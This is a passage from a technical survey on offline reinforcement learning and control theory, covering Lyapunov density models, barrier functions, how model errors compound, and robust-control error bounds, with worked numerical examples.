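The strictest density filter came closest, but it changed the controller's actions much more, even though its density model received the true state instead of images. In the corridor, its changes totalled 751, compared with 278. The simple filters searched only 200 random actions at each step, however, and if none passed, they let the original action through. Some of their collisions may come from that rule rather than from checking density one step at a time.

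The barrier function has no guarantee like the LDM's theorem, because training encourages its conditions to hold only at a finite number of points. It also depends on two learned models on inputs unlike their training data. The imitation model estimates which actions are improbable, and the dynamics model predicts the results of those actions.

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, found that this way of generating unsafe examples can make controllers perform much worse. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the in-distribution barrier function lowered the average success rate of two imitation-learned controllers from 95% to 9%. The recorded paths lay close together, so an improbable action on one path often led to a state on another, and the same states served as both safe and unsafe examples. With camera images, where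 the examples overlapped less, the barrier function reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 29% to 12% for the same kinds of controller. On a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit, it more than tripled the average safety cost.

Their own method uses recordings with both safe and unsafe states, and adds a conservative term that lowers B at states that random actions would lead to. It kept the success rate in the two-dimensional task at 94% and had no collisions with these controllers in either navigation task. It also reduced the swimming robot's cost by about 60%. Tabbara and Sibai trained all the filters with the same general settings and report that the older method is sensitive to its density threshold, so more tuning might have narrowed the gap. Their method has no formal guarantee, and its conservative term relies on a learned dynamics model to predict where random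 actions lead.

*V-OCBF* (2025) removes that dependence from training. It learns the barrier function without a dynamics model, because such a model would extrapolate into actions the data don't support. The filter still needs a learned dynamics model in operation to determine which actions satisfy the condition. Other filters look for unavoidable failures in the latent space of a world model, so they rely on the model's predictions throughout.

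### Choosing among imagined futures

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a method that builds on the LDM and needs no additional training. It starts with a transformer, a network that predicts sequences, which has already learned to control a system from recordings. The transformer predicts several possible trajectories from the current state and estimates how likely each step is. The method then selects the trajectory whose least likely step is most likely. This applies the LDM's minimum and maximum to a handful of samples instead of all possible action sequences.

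A fragment of the selected trajectory then serves as a prompt, an example that the transformer continues. The method generates a second set of trajectories from this prompt, selects the one that most often satisfies a Lyapunov-style condition, and uses a fragment of it to guide the real system.

On twelve navigation tasks with hazards, this lowered one controller's average safety cost from 1.18 to 0.895, where 1 is the permitted limit, and barely changed its average reward. The cost fell on nine tasks and rose on three. The controller's recordings came largely from experts who avoided hazards, so the common states tended to be safe, and Han and colleagues attribute the improvement to this overlap. They acknowledge that the method's safety depends on how well the dataset covers the task.

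Han and colleagues also prove that as the number of imagined trajectories grows, the selected trajectory becomes more likely to stay in the desired set. This bound applies to an imagined trajectory and an estimated density. If the model wrongly predicts that a dangerous route is familiar and safe, sampling more trajectories won't correct the error.

### Returning to the data after leaving them

An LDM's guarantee applies to a system that starts inside the permitted set and follows its dynamics exactly. A gust of wind or a push can move a real system outside that set. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning therefore also train policies to return to familiar states, a technique called state correction. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines this technique with the more usual penalty on unfamiliar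 actions.

In *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2026) use density for this purpose and cite the LDM as a precedent. They add random noise to recorded states to imitate unfamiliar ones, and reward the policy for actions that lead back to states with a high estimated density. One model both predicts the next state and estimates its density. The reward stops rising once the estimated density reaches a threshold, because the aim is to reach sufficiently familiar states, not the most common ones.

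The density reward depends only on the density of the next state, so it wouldn't reveal the trap in the integer example. States −1, 1 and 2 each make up a sixth of the data, so the reward doesn't favor left over right at state 0, or discourage moving to state 2.

A density-based policy may still help after a disturbance. Jiang and colleagues pushed three simulated robots into unfamiliar states with slight, moderate and large forces. With large forces, the two-legged walker lost 14.4% of its normal score under the density-based policy, compared with 29.9% under a method trained to be robust to small changes in its inputs. An earlier state-correction method by Jiang, Yao and Tan, which prefers actions that restore the recorded distribution of states, lost a smaller share of its score than the density-based policy in seven of the nine tests. The density-based policy still had the higher final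 score in seven of the nine, mostly because it scored higher without the pushes.

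## How does estimation error weaken a guarantee of staying in-distribution?

With a perfect Lyapunov density model (LDM), a planner whose first action passes the threshold c can keep the data density at or above c forever. A learned LDM has errors, and Kang and colleagues derived a bound that accounts for them. The bound still covers every future step, but it weakens very quickly as the threshold falls.

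The bound depends mainly on four quantities. The log-density error ε_p is the largest gap between the estimated and true log-densities. Each round of LDM training fits a network to the updated values, and the fitting error ε_ls is the average mismatch over the data distribution in the worst round. The discount γ reduces the weight of later steps. The recoverability R is the largest factor by which any sequence of actions can raise the density above its starting value.

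### How fitting errors add up

Suppose two candidate LDMs, G₁ and G₂, are each updated once. The new value at a state-action pair is the larger of the pair's negative log-density and γ times the lowest value of any action at the next state. Taking a maximum or minimum never increases a difference, so the new values differ by at most γ times the difference between G₁ and G₂ for some action at the next state. After t updates, the values differ by at most γ^t times the original difference at some pair t steps later.

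An error made t rounds before the end of training therefore shrinks by a factor of γ^t, but it also spreads to the pairs from which the system can reach the original one. Since ε_ls is an average over the data, the proof has to convert an average over starting pairs into an average over later pairs, and this costs a factor of R. Adding up the rounds gives R·ε_ls·(1 + γ + γ² + …), so after enough training

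average LDM error ≤ R·ε_ls/(1−γ).

With R = 10, ε_ls = 0.00001 and γ = 0.99, the average error is at most 0.01.

However, R measures how far the density can rise, and the conversion needs the opposite ratio, which measures how far it can fall. Suppose a common state, with 99% of the data, always leads to a rare one, with 1%, where the system then stays. The density never rises, so R = 1. If every round of training misses the rare state's value by 0.1, then ε_ls = 0.001, and with γ = 0.9 the bound is 0.01. But the update passes 0.9 of the rare state's error on to the common state, so the average error is 0.09. The definition is probably a slip, because Kang and colleagues describe a one-step version of the ratio as showing how much the density can decrease.

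The bound holds if R is the largest possible fall and no two starting pairs lead to the same later pair. If two pairs do, the proof must compare whole distributions, as concentrability does. From here on, R means the largest fall, which is infinite if the planner can try a move that is not in the data. In the integer example from the previous section, the wrong value that lets the planner enter the trap adds nothing to ε_ls, because it belongs to a move with zero probability in the data.

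### Dividing by the threshold

A planner needs the LDM to be accurate at the state-action pair it is about to choose. If that pair has probability P and the average error is A, the error there can be as large as A/P, which happens when all the error is at that pair. An average error of 0.002 allows an error of 0.2 at a pair with probability 0.01, and an error of 20 at a pair with probability 0.0001. Because LDM values are logarithms, an error of 20 is a factor of about 500 million in density.

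Kang and colleagues raise the learned LDM to the density model's own estimate wherever it is lower. Any pair that passes the threshold then has a true probability of at least c·e^(−ε_p), and the LDM's error there is at most A·e^(ε_p)/c. Without discounting, this leads to the following guarantee. For every later time t, some sequence of actions achieves

log P(s_t,a_t) ≥ log c − (R·K_fin·ε_ls + ε_fin)·e^(ε_p)/c − ε_p.

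This version assumes that after K_fin steps, whatever the controller has done, the LDM differs from the current negative log-density by at most ε_fin. Fitting error then accumulates over only K_fin rounds. Kang and colleagues suggest that this assumption may hold for stable systems.

The table uses R = 10, K_fin = 20, ε_ls = 0.00001, ε_fin = 0 and ε_p = 0.1.

| Threshold c | Loss in log-density | Guaranteed density |
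|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.007 |
| 0.001 | 2.3 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 22 | 2×10^−14 |

Lowering the threshold by a factor of 100 lowers the guaranteed density by a factor of about 300 billion. Useful plans often require a low threshold, so the guarantee is weakest where it is most needed. At the lowest threshold, the assumption about R alone gives a stronger bound than the theorem. If no sequence of actions can reduce the density more than tenfold, a system that starts at 0.00009 never falls below 0.000009, with or without an LDM.

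The fitting error in this example is also optimistic. An appendix bounds ε_ls by a term proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of transitions, plus a term for how badly the best available network fits the updates. Even with the second term at zero and every unknown factor in the first set to 1, an ε_ls of 0.00001 would require about 1.4 trillion transitions. The hopping robot's 8.5 million transitions give 0.004, though the actual error may be much smaller than this worst-case figure. Rare data weaken this bound too, because one of the factors set to 1 is the largest negative log-density that the density model gives to any possible pair. That factor is about 9 if the rarest pair has an estimated probability of 0.0001.

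*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* reaches a similar factor through a different analysis. Its algorithm assigns zero future value to state-action pairs whose estimated density is below a threshold b. The paper bounds how much worse the learned policy is than the best policy that rarely leaves the permitted pairs. Most of the error terms in this bound are multiplied by U/b, where U is the highest density that any policy can produce. The density error enters as an average, so the estimate doesn't have to be uniformly accurate in the tail, but this error is also multiplied by U/b. With U = 1, b = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the density error must be below about 0.0000017 for its term to be smaller than the largest possible return.

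Both analyses limit how fast the threshold can fall as data accumulate. If the error shrinks as 1/√n, lowering the threshold tenfold requires 100 times the data to keep the same ratio of error to threshold. For discrete problems, *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* suggests the common-sense rule of requiring a fixed number of expected samples, which makes the threshold b proportional to 1/n. Under this rule, the sampling-error part of the paper's bound grows with more data.

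### The price of discounting

Without a discount, the LDM update is not a contraction, meaning that repeating it need not shrink errors. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reason for discounting in Hamilton–Jacobi safety analysis, which computes how close a system will come to violating a constraint. Discounting keeps the sum of errors finite without any assumption about K_fin. However, it also shrinks the log-density t steps ahead by a factor of γ^t, and recovering the true log-density means dividing by that factor:

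log P(s_t,a_t) ≥ γ^(−t)·[log c − R·ε_ls·e^(ε_p)/(c(1−γ))] − ε_p.

With γ = 0.99 and no fitting or density error, a threshold of 0.01 guarantees a density of about 0.006 after 10 steps and about 3×10^−6 after 100. With γ = 0.9, which Kang and colleagues used for blood glucose, the guaranteed density falls below 2×10^−6 after 10 steps. Raising γ toward 1 slows this decay but increases the fitting term, which is ten times larger at 0.999 than at 0.99.

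Another version of the bound replaces R with r, the largest factor by which the density can change in one step, and holds only if γ is below 1/r. If the density can halve in one step, γ must be below 0.5, and a log-density ten steps ahead then counts for less than a thousandth of its value.

### What the bound assumes about density

The main version of the guarantee assumes that a single error bound ε_p holds everywhere, even in the tail. Raising ε_p from 0.1 to 2.3, which allows estimates to be wrong by up to a factor of ten, lowers the guarantee at c = 0.001 from 0.0001 to about 2×10^−13.

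The weaker version in the appendix allows the density error to exceed ε_p on a share δ_p of the state-action space. The guarantee then holds "with probability at least 1 − 2δ_p", but this probability is over pairs drawn uniformly from the whole space, which is not how a planner chooses them. In the hopping robot's 15 dimensions, a region that spans half the range in every dimension is only 0.003% of the volume. With δ_p = 0.01%, the density error could exceed ε_p throughout that region, even if the robot spent all its time there. The factor of 2 also covers only the starting pair and one later pair. Over 1,000 steps with δ_p = 0.001, the same argument gives no guarantee for the trajectory as a whole.

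*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) notes that a threshold set from held-out data accepts the intended share of familiar inputs only if the test inputs resemble the held-out ones, and that this guarantee doesn't automatically extend to states that a new policy reaches.

With continuous states and actions, as in all three experimental tasks, a single pair has zero probability. The division by P is then impossible, so the pointwise guarantee doesn't directly apply. Kang and colleagues instead bound the total volume of pairs that have a density of at least c but an LDM error of at least a. Their argument gives a bound of A/(a·c), although the printed formula leaves c out of one of its two terms. If each of the robot's 15 dimensions runs from 0 to 1, then with A = 0.002, a = 1 and c = 0.1, the bound is 0.02. A cube of that volume spans 77% of the range in every dimension.

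Another appendix extends the analysis to observations, such as a single camera image, that don't reveal the full state. It treats the average next observation as the actual one and adds an error term for the variation around it. The average may be something that never occurs, like a van on the traffic island.

### A safe sequence exists, but the planner must find it

The theorem guarantees that some sequence of actions keeps the density above the bound, but not that the learned policy will choose that sequence. The analysis assumes exact minimisation over actions, while the practical algorithm relies on a trained actor. Kang and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies anew whenever the planner takes an action that passes the threshold. But errors in the LDM may leave the planner with no such action at the next step, and it then executes whatever the actor proposes.

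Kang and colleagues also bound the gap between predicted and actual reward, assuming that the model's reward error at a pair is at most ε_r/√P. Their formula fails for accurate models. With ε_r = 0.01, ε_p = 0.1, γ = 0.99, c = 0.25, 100 steps and no fitting error, it gives an upper limit of about −376 for an absolute difference, which can't be negative. The proof uses the inequality 1/√x ≤ 1 − log x, which holds only for x between about 0.08 and 1, and x is above 1 for an accurate model. Applying the assumption directly avoids this problem and, with the same ε_r, limits the reward error per step to about 0.12, 1 and 66,000 at the three guaranteed densities in the table.

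For comparison, Kang and colleagues derive a bound for a planner that checks only the density of each planned step. It requires the log-density and the dynamics to change smoothly, and its error term is also divided by c. The bound covers only the H steps of the planning horizon. A better proof could not extend it further, because the integer example shows that the density after the horizon can be arbitrarily low.

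The LDM does better in this comparison partly because of its extra assumption. If the density can never fall by more than a factor of R, a planner with a plain density check also has a permanent lower limit, c·e^(−ε_p)/R. In the example with c = 0.0001, that limit is 0.000009, far above the LDM's 2×10^−14. The LDM's bound is clearly better only when its errors are small compared with c.

The integer example also shows how small the errors must be. For a trap two steps away, the highest usable threshold is 1/6, and the learned LDM provably avoids the trap if ε_p is below about 0.077, assuming a perfect fit. For a trap 20 steps away, the highest threshold is 1/42, and ε_p must be below about 0.012, so the density estimates must be accurate to about 1%.

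### Can a better analysis tighten the bound?

Even a loose bound can show which errors matter. In the undiscounted version, halving any one of ε_ls, R or K_fin has the same effect, which is greatest at low thresholds. A uniform density error of 0.1 has little effect by comparison. The worst case requires nearly all of the fitting error to fall on one rare pair that the planner then chooses. This would be unlikely if the planner chose at random, but its search may favor such pairs. The LDM's good results in simulation are therefore compatible with a very weak guarantee.

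The guarantee is loose partly because the fitting error is measured as a mean absolute error. If a pair has probability P, its squared error is at most the mean squared error divided by P, so its error is at most the root-mean-square error divided by √P. The same proof then gives √R in place of R and √c in place of c. With a root-mean-square error of 0.00001 and the other values as before, a threshold of 0.0001 guarantees a density of about 0.00008 instead of 2×10^−14. Requiring a root-mean-square error this small is stricter than requiring the same mean absolute error, because squaring gives more weight to large errors on rare pairs. But training minimises squared error, and the appendix's sample-size bound already controls it. For the hopping robot's dataset, with the figure of 0.004, the guaranteed density at c = 0.0001 is still only about 10^−16.

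Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos (2010), in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, had already made a similar improvement for reinforcement learning. They showed that the loss in performance depends on the expected square of a density ratio rather than its largest value, and that errors in later rounds of training matter most. For the gravel shortcut from an earlier section, the root of the expected squared ratio is 50, which gives a bound of 52 minutes on the planner's average error. The largest ratio gives a bound of about 5,000 minutes, and the true average error is 15.5 minutes.

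Other analyses bound the return instead of the density at each step. In *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a policy to reduce a patient's heart pump support. They subtract a penalty from the reward where the estimated log-density is low, and prove that the true return is at least the penalised return in the model, minus an error term. The bound averages over the state-action pairs that the policy visits in the model, so nothing in it is divided by a threshold. But it assumes that the dynamics model's error is small wherever the estimated density is high. If the density model wrongly gives a high density to unfamiliar pairs where the dynamics model is inaccurate, the guarantee no longer holds. The error term is also large. With γ = 0.99, an irreducible model error of 0.01 can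 make it 99% of the largest possible return.

Han and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of leaving the desired set, treating the imagined pairs as independent draws from the dataset. One term in the bound is the chance that every pair in every trajectory exceeds the energy limit, although a single such pair is enough to leave the set. If each pair has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, there is a 67% chance that five 50-step trajectories all contain at least one such pair. The corresponding term in the proof is 0.05^250, which is practically zero.

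A uniform bound on the error would remove the division by c. *State-action control barrier functions* (2023) assumes such a bound for a learned safety function and proves that a modified filter keeps the system safe if the error is small enough. Any continuous approximation has some finite error on a bounded region, but an engineer can't work out how large it is from that fact alone.

*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) estimates a uniform error by sampling states evenly from the whole permitted region and limiting how sharply the learned function can change between them. In d dimensions, the error falls as N^(−1/(d+2)) with N samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a two-jointed robot arm with d = 10, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as many samples. The paper reports that 10,000 to 100,000 samples per update still give informative bounds for this arm. A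 planner limited to a fixed dataset can't draw such samples because it has only the states that were recorded.

*Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features* (2023) says there is "no hope" of accurately estimating the distribution of states that a policy visits if the data don't cover those states. It therefore caps the ratio between the policy's distribution and the data distribution, estimates the capped distribution, and counts the part cut off as a separate error. This error is zero when the data cover the policy well enough. Otherwise, more samples from the same source don't change it.

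## How much model error can a controller tolerate?

A density guard limits where the planner goes in order to limit the dynamics model's error. How strict the guard must be depends on how much error the controller can tolerate, which varies enormously between systems. In one simple system, a 5% model error raises the control cost by 2%, while in another, a 0.01% error makes the system unstable.

### The simulation lemma

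If the next state is partly random, the model predicts a probability for each possible next state. Suppose that, at every state and action, the model assigns at most a share m of this probability to the wrong next states and gets the reward wrong by at most ε_R. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous one's, so the total can't exceed 1/(1−γ). For a fixed policy, let V(s) be the expected total reward from state s in reality and V̂(s) the same total in the model. The simulation lemma states that

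|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γm/(1−γ)².

To prove it, write each total as the immediate reward plus γ times the expected total from the next state, and subtract one from the other:

V(s) − V̂(s) = [R(s) − R̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)]·V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′)·[V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

Here P and P̂ are the true and predicted probabilities of the next state s′ under the policy. The first difference is at most ε_R. The second is at most γm/(1−γ), because at worst the model moves a share m of the probability between a state with value 1/(1−γ) and a state with value 0. The third is at most γ times D, the largest gap between V and V̂ at any state. So D ≤ ε_R + γm/(1−γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma. The horizon 1/(1−γ) appears twice because a wrong transition can affect all later rewards, and the model can make this error at every step.

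In a university lecture, Jamieson gives an exact equation for the case where only the transitions are wrong: Q − Q̂ = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V, where Q is the expected total reward after a given first action. The matrix (I − γP̂)⁻¹ gives the discounted number of visits to each state and action in the model. Errors matter only at states and actions the policy visits in the model, so a guard that restricts planned states and actions can help.

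*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the lemma overestimates the effect of model error because its proof counts the same misplaced probability repeatedly. After t steps, the true and predicted distributions still share at least (1−m)^t of their probability. The paper uses this overlap to derive the tightest bound possible without further assumptions. The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.99 and exact rewards, where the largest possible total discounted reward is 100.

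| Misplaced probability per step | Simulation lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 50 |
| 10% | 990 | 91 |

In the worst case, a state earns a reward of 1 forever in reality, but in the model the system leaves it with probability m at each step and earns nothing afterwards. With m = 1%, this shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50. A planner can lose up to twice the bound, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the planner chooses. At this horizon, an error of 1% per step therefore leaves the planner with practically no guarantee.

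The first version of the lemma comes from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), which studies a learner that explores. The algorithm counts a state as known once the learner has tried every action there often enough, and its model replaces all other states with a single one that the system never leaves. This guards against model error by counting visits, although the learner may also head for the unknown states to collect data. With N states, a horizon of T steps, a largest return of G and a permitted error of ε, the required number of visits to each state grows as (NTG/ε)⁴. For N = T = G = 100 and ε = 10, this is 10²⁰ visits, ignoring constants. The proof was meant to show that the number grows only polynomially, and later versions of the lemma are much less demanding.

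The lemma requires a bound on the largest error at any state and action, whereas training controls only the average error on the data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound that uses the average error but adds a term for the difference between the new policy and the one that produced the data. With rewards of at most 1, this term is 2√2·√ε_π/(1−γ)², where ε_π is the largest KL divergence between the two policies at any state. For γ = 0.99, the term exceeds the largest possible total reward unless ε_π is below about 0.0000125 nats. Gaussian policies with the same spread meet this limit only if their mean actions are within 0.005 standard deviations of each other. For larger policy changes, the bound guarantees almost nothing, even if the model fits its data perfectly. Training a model to reproduce the distribution of whole trajectories can make the model-error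 term grow in proportion to the horizon instead of its square, but it doesn't change the policy term.

### How prediction errors compound

The simulation lemma treats all wrong next states alike, whether they are a millimetre or a kilometre from the right one. If the model is slightly wrong about a position, it is more useful to follow the distance between the predicted and real states. Suppose that each prediction is off by at most e, and that the true dynamics stretch distances by at most a factor L per step. If the predicted state is already off by δ_t, the next one is off by at most

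δ_{t+1} ≤ e + L·δ_t,

because the model adds a new error and the dynamics stretch the old one. Starting from the correct state, the error after T steps is at most e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)). The table gives this bound for e = 1 mm.

| Stretching factor L | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm | 10 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 1.2 m | 138 m |

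If the dynamics shrink distances (L < 1), the prediction error never exceeds e/(1−L), however long the prediction runs. If they stretch distances (L > 1), training a more accurate model delays large errors only slightly. With L = 1.1, reducing e tenfold postpones any given large error by about 24 steps. These are worst cases in which every error pushes in the same direction. For L = 1 and independent errors with mean zero, the typical error after 100 steps would be about 10 mm instead of 100 mm.

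*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar bound for random dynamics, in which L is the smaller of the stretching factors of the real system and the model. Using the model's factor also means the proof needs accurate one-step predictions only at real states, not at states the model predicts. But forcing a model to have a small factor can make it less accurate if the real system stretches distances.

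One way to slow this growth is to predict several steps at once, so that the model doesn't have to use its own predictions as inputs, but the survey notes that the dynamics over several steps can be much more complicated, so the direct prediction may be worse. Another is to keep the one-step model but train it on its own predictions. In *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) do this for SALT, a world model for planning from images, by feeding each predicted latent state back into the model for five steps and penalising the error at every step. They also make the next latent state an affine function of the current one, z′ = A(a)z + b(a), where A and b depend on the action a. Two latent states that differ by δ then differ by exactly A(a)δ one step later, so how an error grows depends only on the actions.

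SALT's one-step error was 1.48 to 2.19 times that of the world model LeWM, yet its average success rate on four tasks was 92.7%, compared with 82.7% for LeWM. Most of the gain came from the robot-arm task Cube, where success rose from 67.3% to 94.0%. The rise on Push-T, from 87.3% to 88.0%, was well within the variation between evaluation runs. Some Cube episodes failed after receiving a much better score from the model before execution than afterwards. Their share fell from 23.3% with LeWM to 2.0% with SALT, so SALT probably left the planner fewer errors to exploit. Zhang and colleagues evaluated only one trained model per method and task, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of the gain.

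### Acting as if the model were true

New measurements can stop errors from accumulating. The benefit is clearest in linear-quadratic control, where the state x follows x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, with action u and random noise w, and the cost is quadratic in x and u. The simplest way to control such a system when A and B are unknown is certainty equivalence, which means estimating A and B, then computing the best controller as if the estimates were exact.

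*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that if the model estimates are off by at most ε, and ε is small enough, the extra cost is at most a constant times ε². The error in the controller is proportional to ε, but the cost is flat at its minimum, the best controller, so a small deviation raises the cost only quadratically. Since ε typically shrinks as 1/√n with n samples, the extra cost shrinks as 1/n.

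A system with one state variable shows how large this tolerance is. Let x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t + w_t, with a cost of x² + u² per step and no limit on u. The best controller is u = −1.618x. Suppose an engineer knows everything except the factor 2.

| Estimate of the factor 2 | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| 1.99 | 0.017% |
| 1.9 | 1.9% |
| 1.5 | 210% |
| 1.4 | unlimited (unstable) |

When the error is small, making it 10 times larger makes the extra cost about 100 times larger, as the theorem predicts. With an estimate of 1.4, the controller corrects too weakly and the state grows without limit. Mania and colleagues point out that a controller designed to withstand estimation error has a guarantee for larger values of ε, but its extra cost is of order ε, so certainty equivalence is better once the estimates are good.

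The result depends heavily on the system being linear. The same A and B apply in every state, so data from ordinary operation are also informative about states the system has never visited. A neural network with a small error on the data can still have a large error in those states.

Even for linear systems, the amount of model error a controller can tolerate can be tiny. If the controller measures the whole state, the best linear-quadratic controller in continuous time stays stable when the actuator is half as strong as the model assumes. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such margin is guaranteed when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements.

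Doyle proved this with an unstable system that has two state variables, only one of which the controller measures. Let q be the penalty on deviations of the state and σ the intensity of the random disturbances, and define f = 2 + √(4+q) and d = 2 + √(4+σ). If the actuator is m times as strong as in the model, the system can be stable only if m < 1 + 1/(df). With q = σ = 60, the best controller therefore fails if the actuator is more than 1% stronger than in the model. With q = σ = 10,000, the limit is about 0.01%.

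The two results are compatible, because the constant in Mania and colleagues' bound and the largest permitted ε depend on the system. Their theorem also covers noisy partial measurements, but for a system like Doyle's it applies only to extremely small errors. A controller that is optimal for the model may lack safety margins because removing them does not worsen its performance in the model.

### Planning for every system within the bound

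Robust control starts from a bound on the model error and requires the controller to work for every system within that bound. Tube model-predictive control applies this idea to planning. The planner uses the model to make a plan, a simple feedback rule keeps the real system close to it, and the planner leaves enough room on both sides for the remaining deviation. The tube is the band around the plan that contains all possible deviations.

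In the doubling system without noise, s_{t+1} = 2s_t + a_t, suppose that actions and states must both stay between −1 and 1, and that the real next state may differ from the prediction by up to e. If the plan has state ŝ and action v at some step, the controller applies a = v − 1.5(s − ŝ). This feedback halves any deviation from the plan at each step, where it would otherwise double. Each step also adds a new error of at most e, so the deviation never exceeds e + e/2 + e/4 + … = 2e. The correction uses up to 3e of the available action.

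For e = 0.1, the planner must keep its planned states between −0.8 and 0.8 and actions between −0.7 and 0.7. The real system then satisfies the original limits for any errors within the bound. No controller can guarantee this if e is above 0.5. From any state, an error of that size can push the system beyond 0.5, and from there the strongest correction can't offset the doubling plus further errors.

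If the error bound varies with the state and action, the tube can replace a density threshold. The planner can enter a region where the model is inaccurate if the wider tube still fits between the limits. However, the bound must hold throughout the tube, including at states outside the plan.

### Where does the bound come from?

Engineers often know the range of a physical quantity, such as the load on a vehicle, but they are not given a range for a learned model's error. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy and Lyapunov-Certificate Learning*, note that methods for stabilising uncertain systems usually rely on known error bounds or distributions, which may be hard to obtain. They instead use samples of the uncertain parameters, such as mass or friction, and require stability for every distribution within a distance r of the samples' distribution.

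To contain the true distribution with a chosen probability, r can shrink no faster than about N^(−1/k) for N samples of k > 2 parameters. With ten parameters, halving r takes about 1,000 times as many samples. The formula for r also relies on the assumption that the distribution has light tails, and it contains constants that describe them. Long and colleagues also assume that they know how each parameter enters the dynamics, so the method covers an unknown friction coefficient but not a force that the model omits.

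For errors of unknown form, one common approach is to model the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A kernel specifies how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. From the data, the Gaussian process then computes a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) at every input x. If the data contain no noise, the true function f satisfies

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B·σ(x),

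where B is an upper limit on the norm of f, a measure of how large and how uneven the function is. With noisy data the multiplier is larger. A robust controller can use the right-hand side as its error bound.

For a fixed kernel, σ(x) depends only on where the recorded inputs lie, not on the outputs observed there. With a single record at distance r from x and a Gaussian kernel of width ℓ, σ(x) is √(1 − e^(−r²/ℓ²)). At r = 0.1 this is 0.10 for ℓ = 1 and 0.47 for ℓ = 0.2, so assuming too smooth a function can make the bound almost five times too small. Engineers can fit ℓ to the data, but the data may come only from the region where the system is smooth.

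Data can prove that B is too small, but no dataset can confirm that it is large enough. Some functions are zero at every recorded input but vary in between. Adding a large enough multiple of one to f leaves the recorded values unchanged but makes the norm exceed any chosen B.

A second approach assumes that the model's error changes by at most K, called a Lipschitz constant, per unit of distance. If the error is e₀ at a recorded input, then at distance r from that input it is at most e₀ + K·r. With e₀ = 0.02 and K = 0.5, a planner that tolerates an error of 0.1 may go up to 0.16 from the recorded input. The largest slope between recorded errors gives a lower limit for K, but the true K may be much larger. The delivery firm's logs contain only dry roads, so they can't be used to estimate the slope at the edge of the ice, where the error can jump within a metre.

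Both approaches replace a density estimate with an assumption about smoothness. The advantage is that one accurate record is evidence that the model is accurate nearby, even if the system has rarely been there. Physics sometimes justifies the assumption, for instance for a drone in still air, but the assumption is doubtful wherever a robot touches something. Smoothness also gives weak bounds in many dimensions. If the hopping robot's 8.5 million records were spread evenly over a 15-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the record nearest to a random point in the cube would typically be at least 0.36 away. With K = 0.5, that distance alone would add 0.18 to the error bound.

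### Data from one controller may not suit another

Control engineers encountered distribution shift long before neural networks, in system identification, which means estimating a model from measurements. A running controller produces only certain combinations of states and actions, so data collected from it may not show what other actions would do.

Suppose an engineer records the system x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t while a controller applies u = −1.5x. In the recordings, the state halves at every step. Every model x_{t+1} = ax_t + bu_t with a − 1.5b = 0.5 fits this data perfectly, including the wrong model with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. For a cost of x² + u² per step, the best controller for that model is u = −0.35x, a weak correction, because in the model the state shrinks by 20% at every step even without control. With this controller, the real system's state grows by 65% at every step.

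More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help. The model would also show no error on held-out data, since those data would contain only pairs with u = −1.5x. A density guard would reject the new controller, but also every other one, including the best, u = −1.618x.

Prior knowledge can widen the choice of controllers. If the engineer knows that b lies between 0.5 and 2, any controller u = −kx with k between 1.25 and 2.25 stabilises every model that fits the recordings. This range includes the best controller.

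The usual remedy is to add random noise to the actions during recording. Mania and colleagues explain that the estimation error then shrinks in proportion to 1/(σ_u√T), where σ_u is the size of the added noise and T is the number of steps. Halving the noise therefore requires four times as many steps for the same accuracy. Larger noise gives a better model sooner but makes the system perform worse during recording, which may be unacceptable for a vehicle or a patient. Engineers can also record new data under the new controller, but this has its own risks.

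### Which prediction errors harm planning?

All these bounds limit the size of the model's error, but some large errors are harmless. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve state variables matter for this task, such as the agent's position and whether it carries the key, while the other six are irrelevant, such as a colour and the position of a moving distractor. They made 48 models by adding noise to a perfect model's predictions in different proportions, and also trained seven neural networks.

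Across all 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total prediction error and −0.84 with error on the relevant variables. Two models with almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, succeeded in 97% and 37% of episodes, because the first had all its added noise on irrelevant variables. Which variables were relevant depended on the task. When the colour determined which of two goals was safe, noise on the colour lowered success from 97% to 82%.

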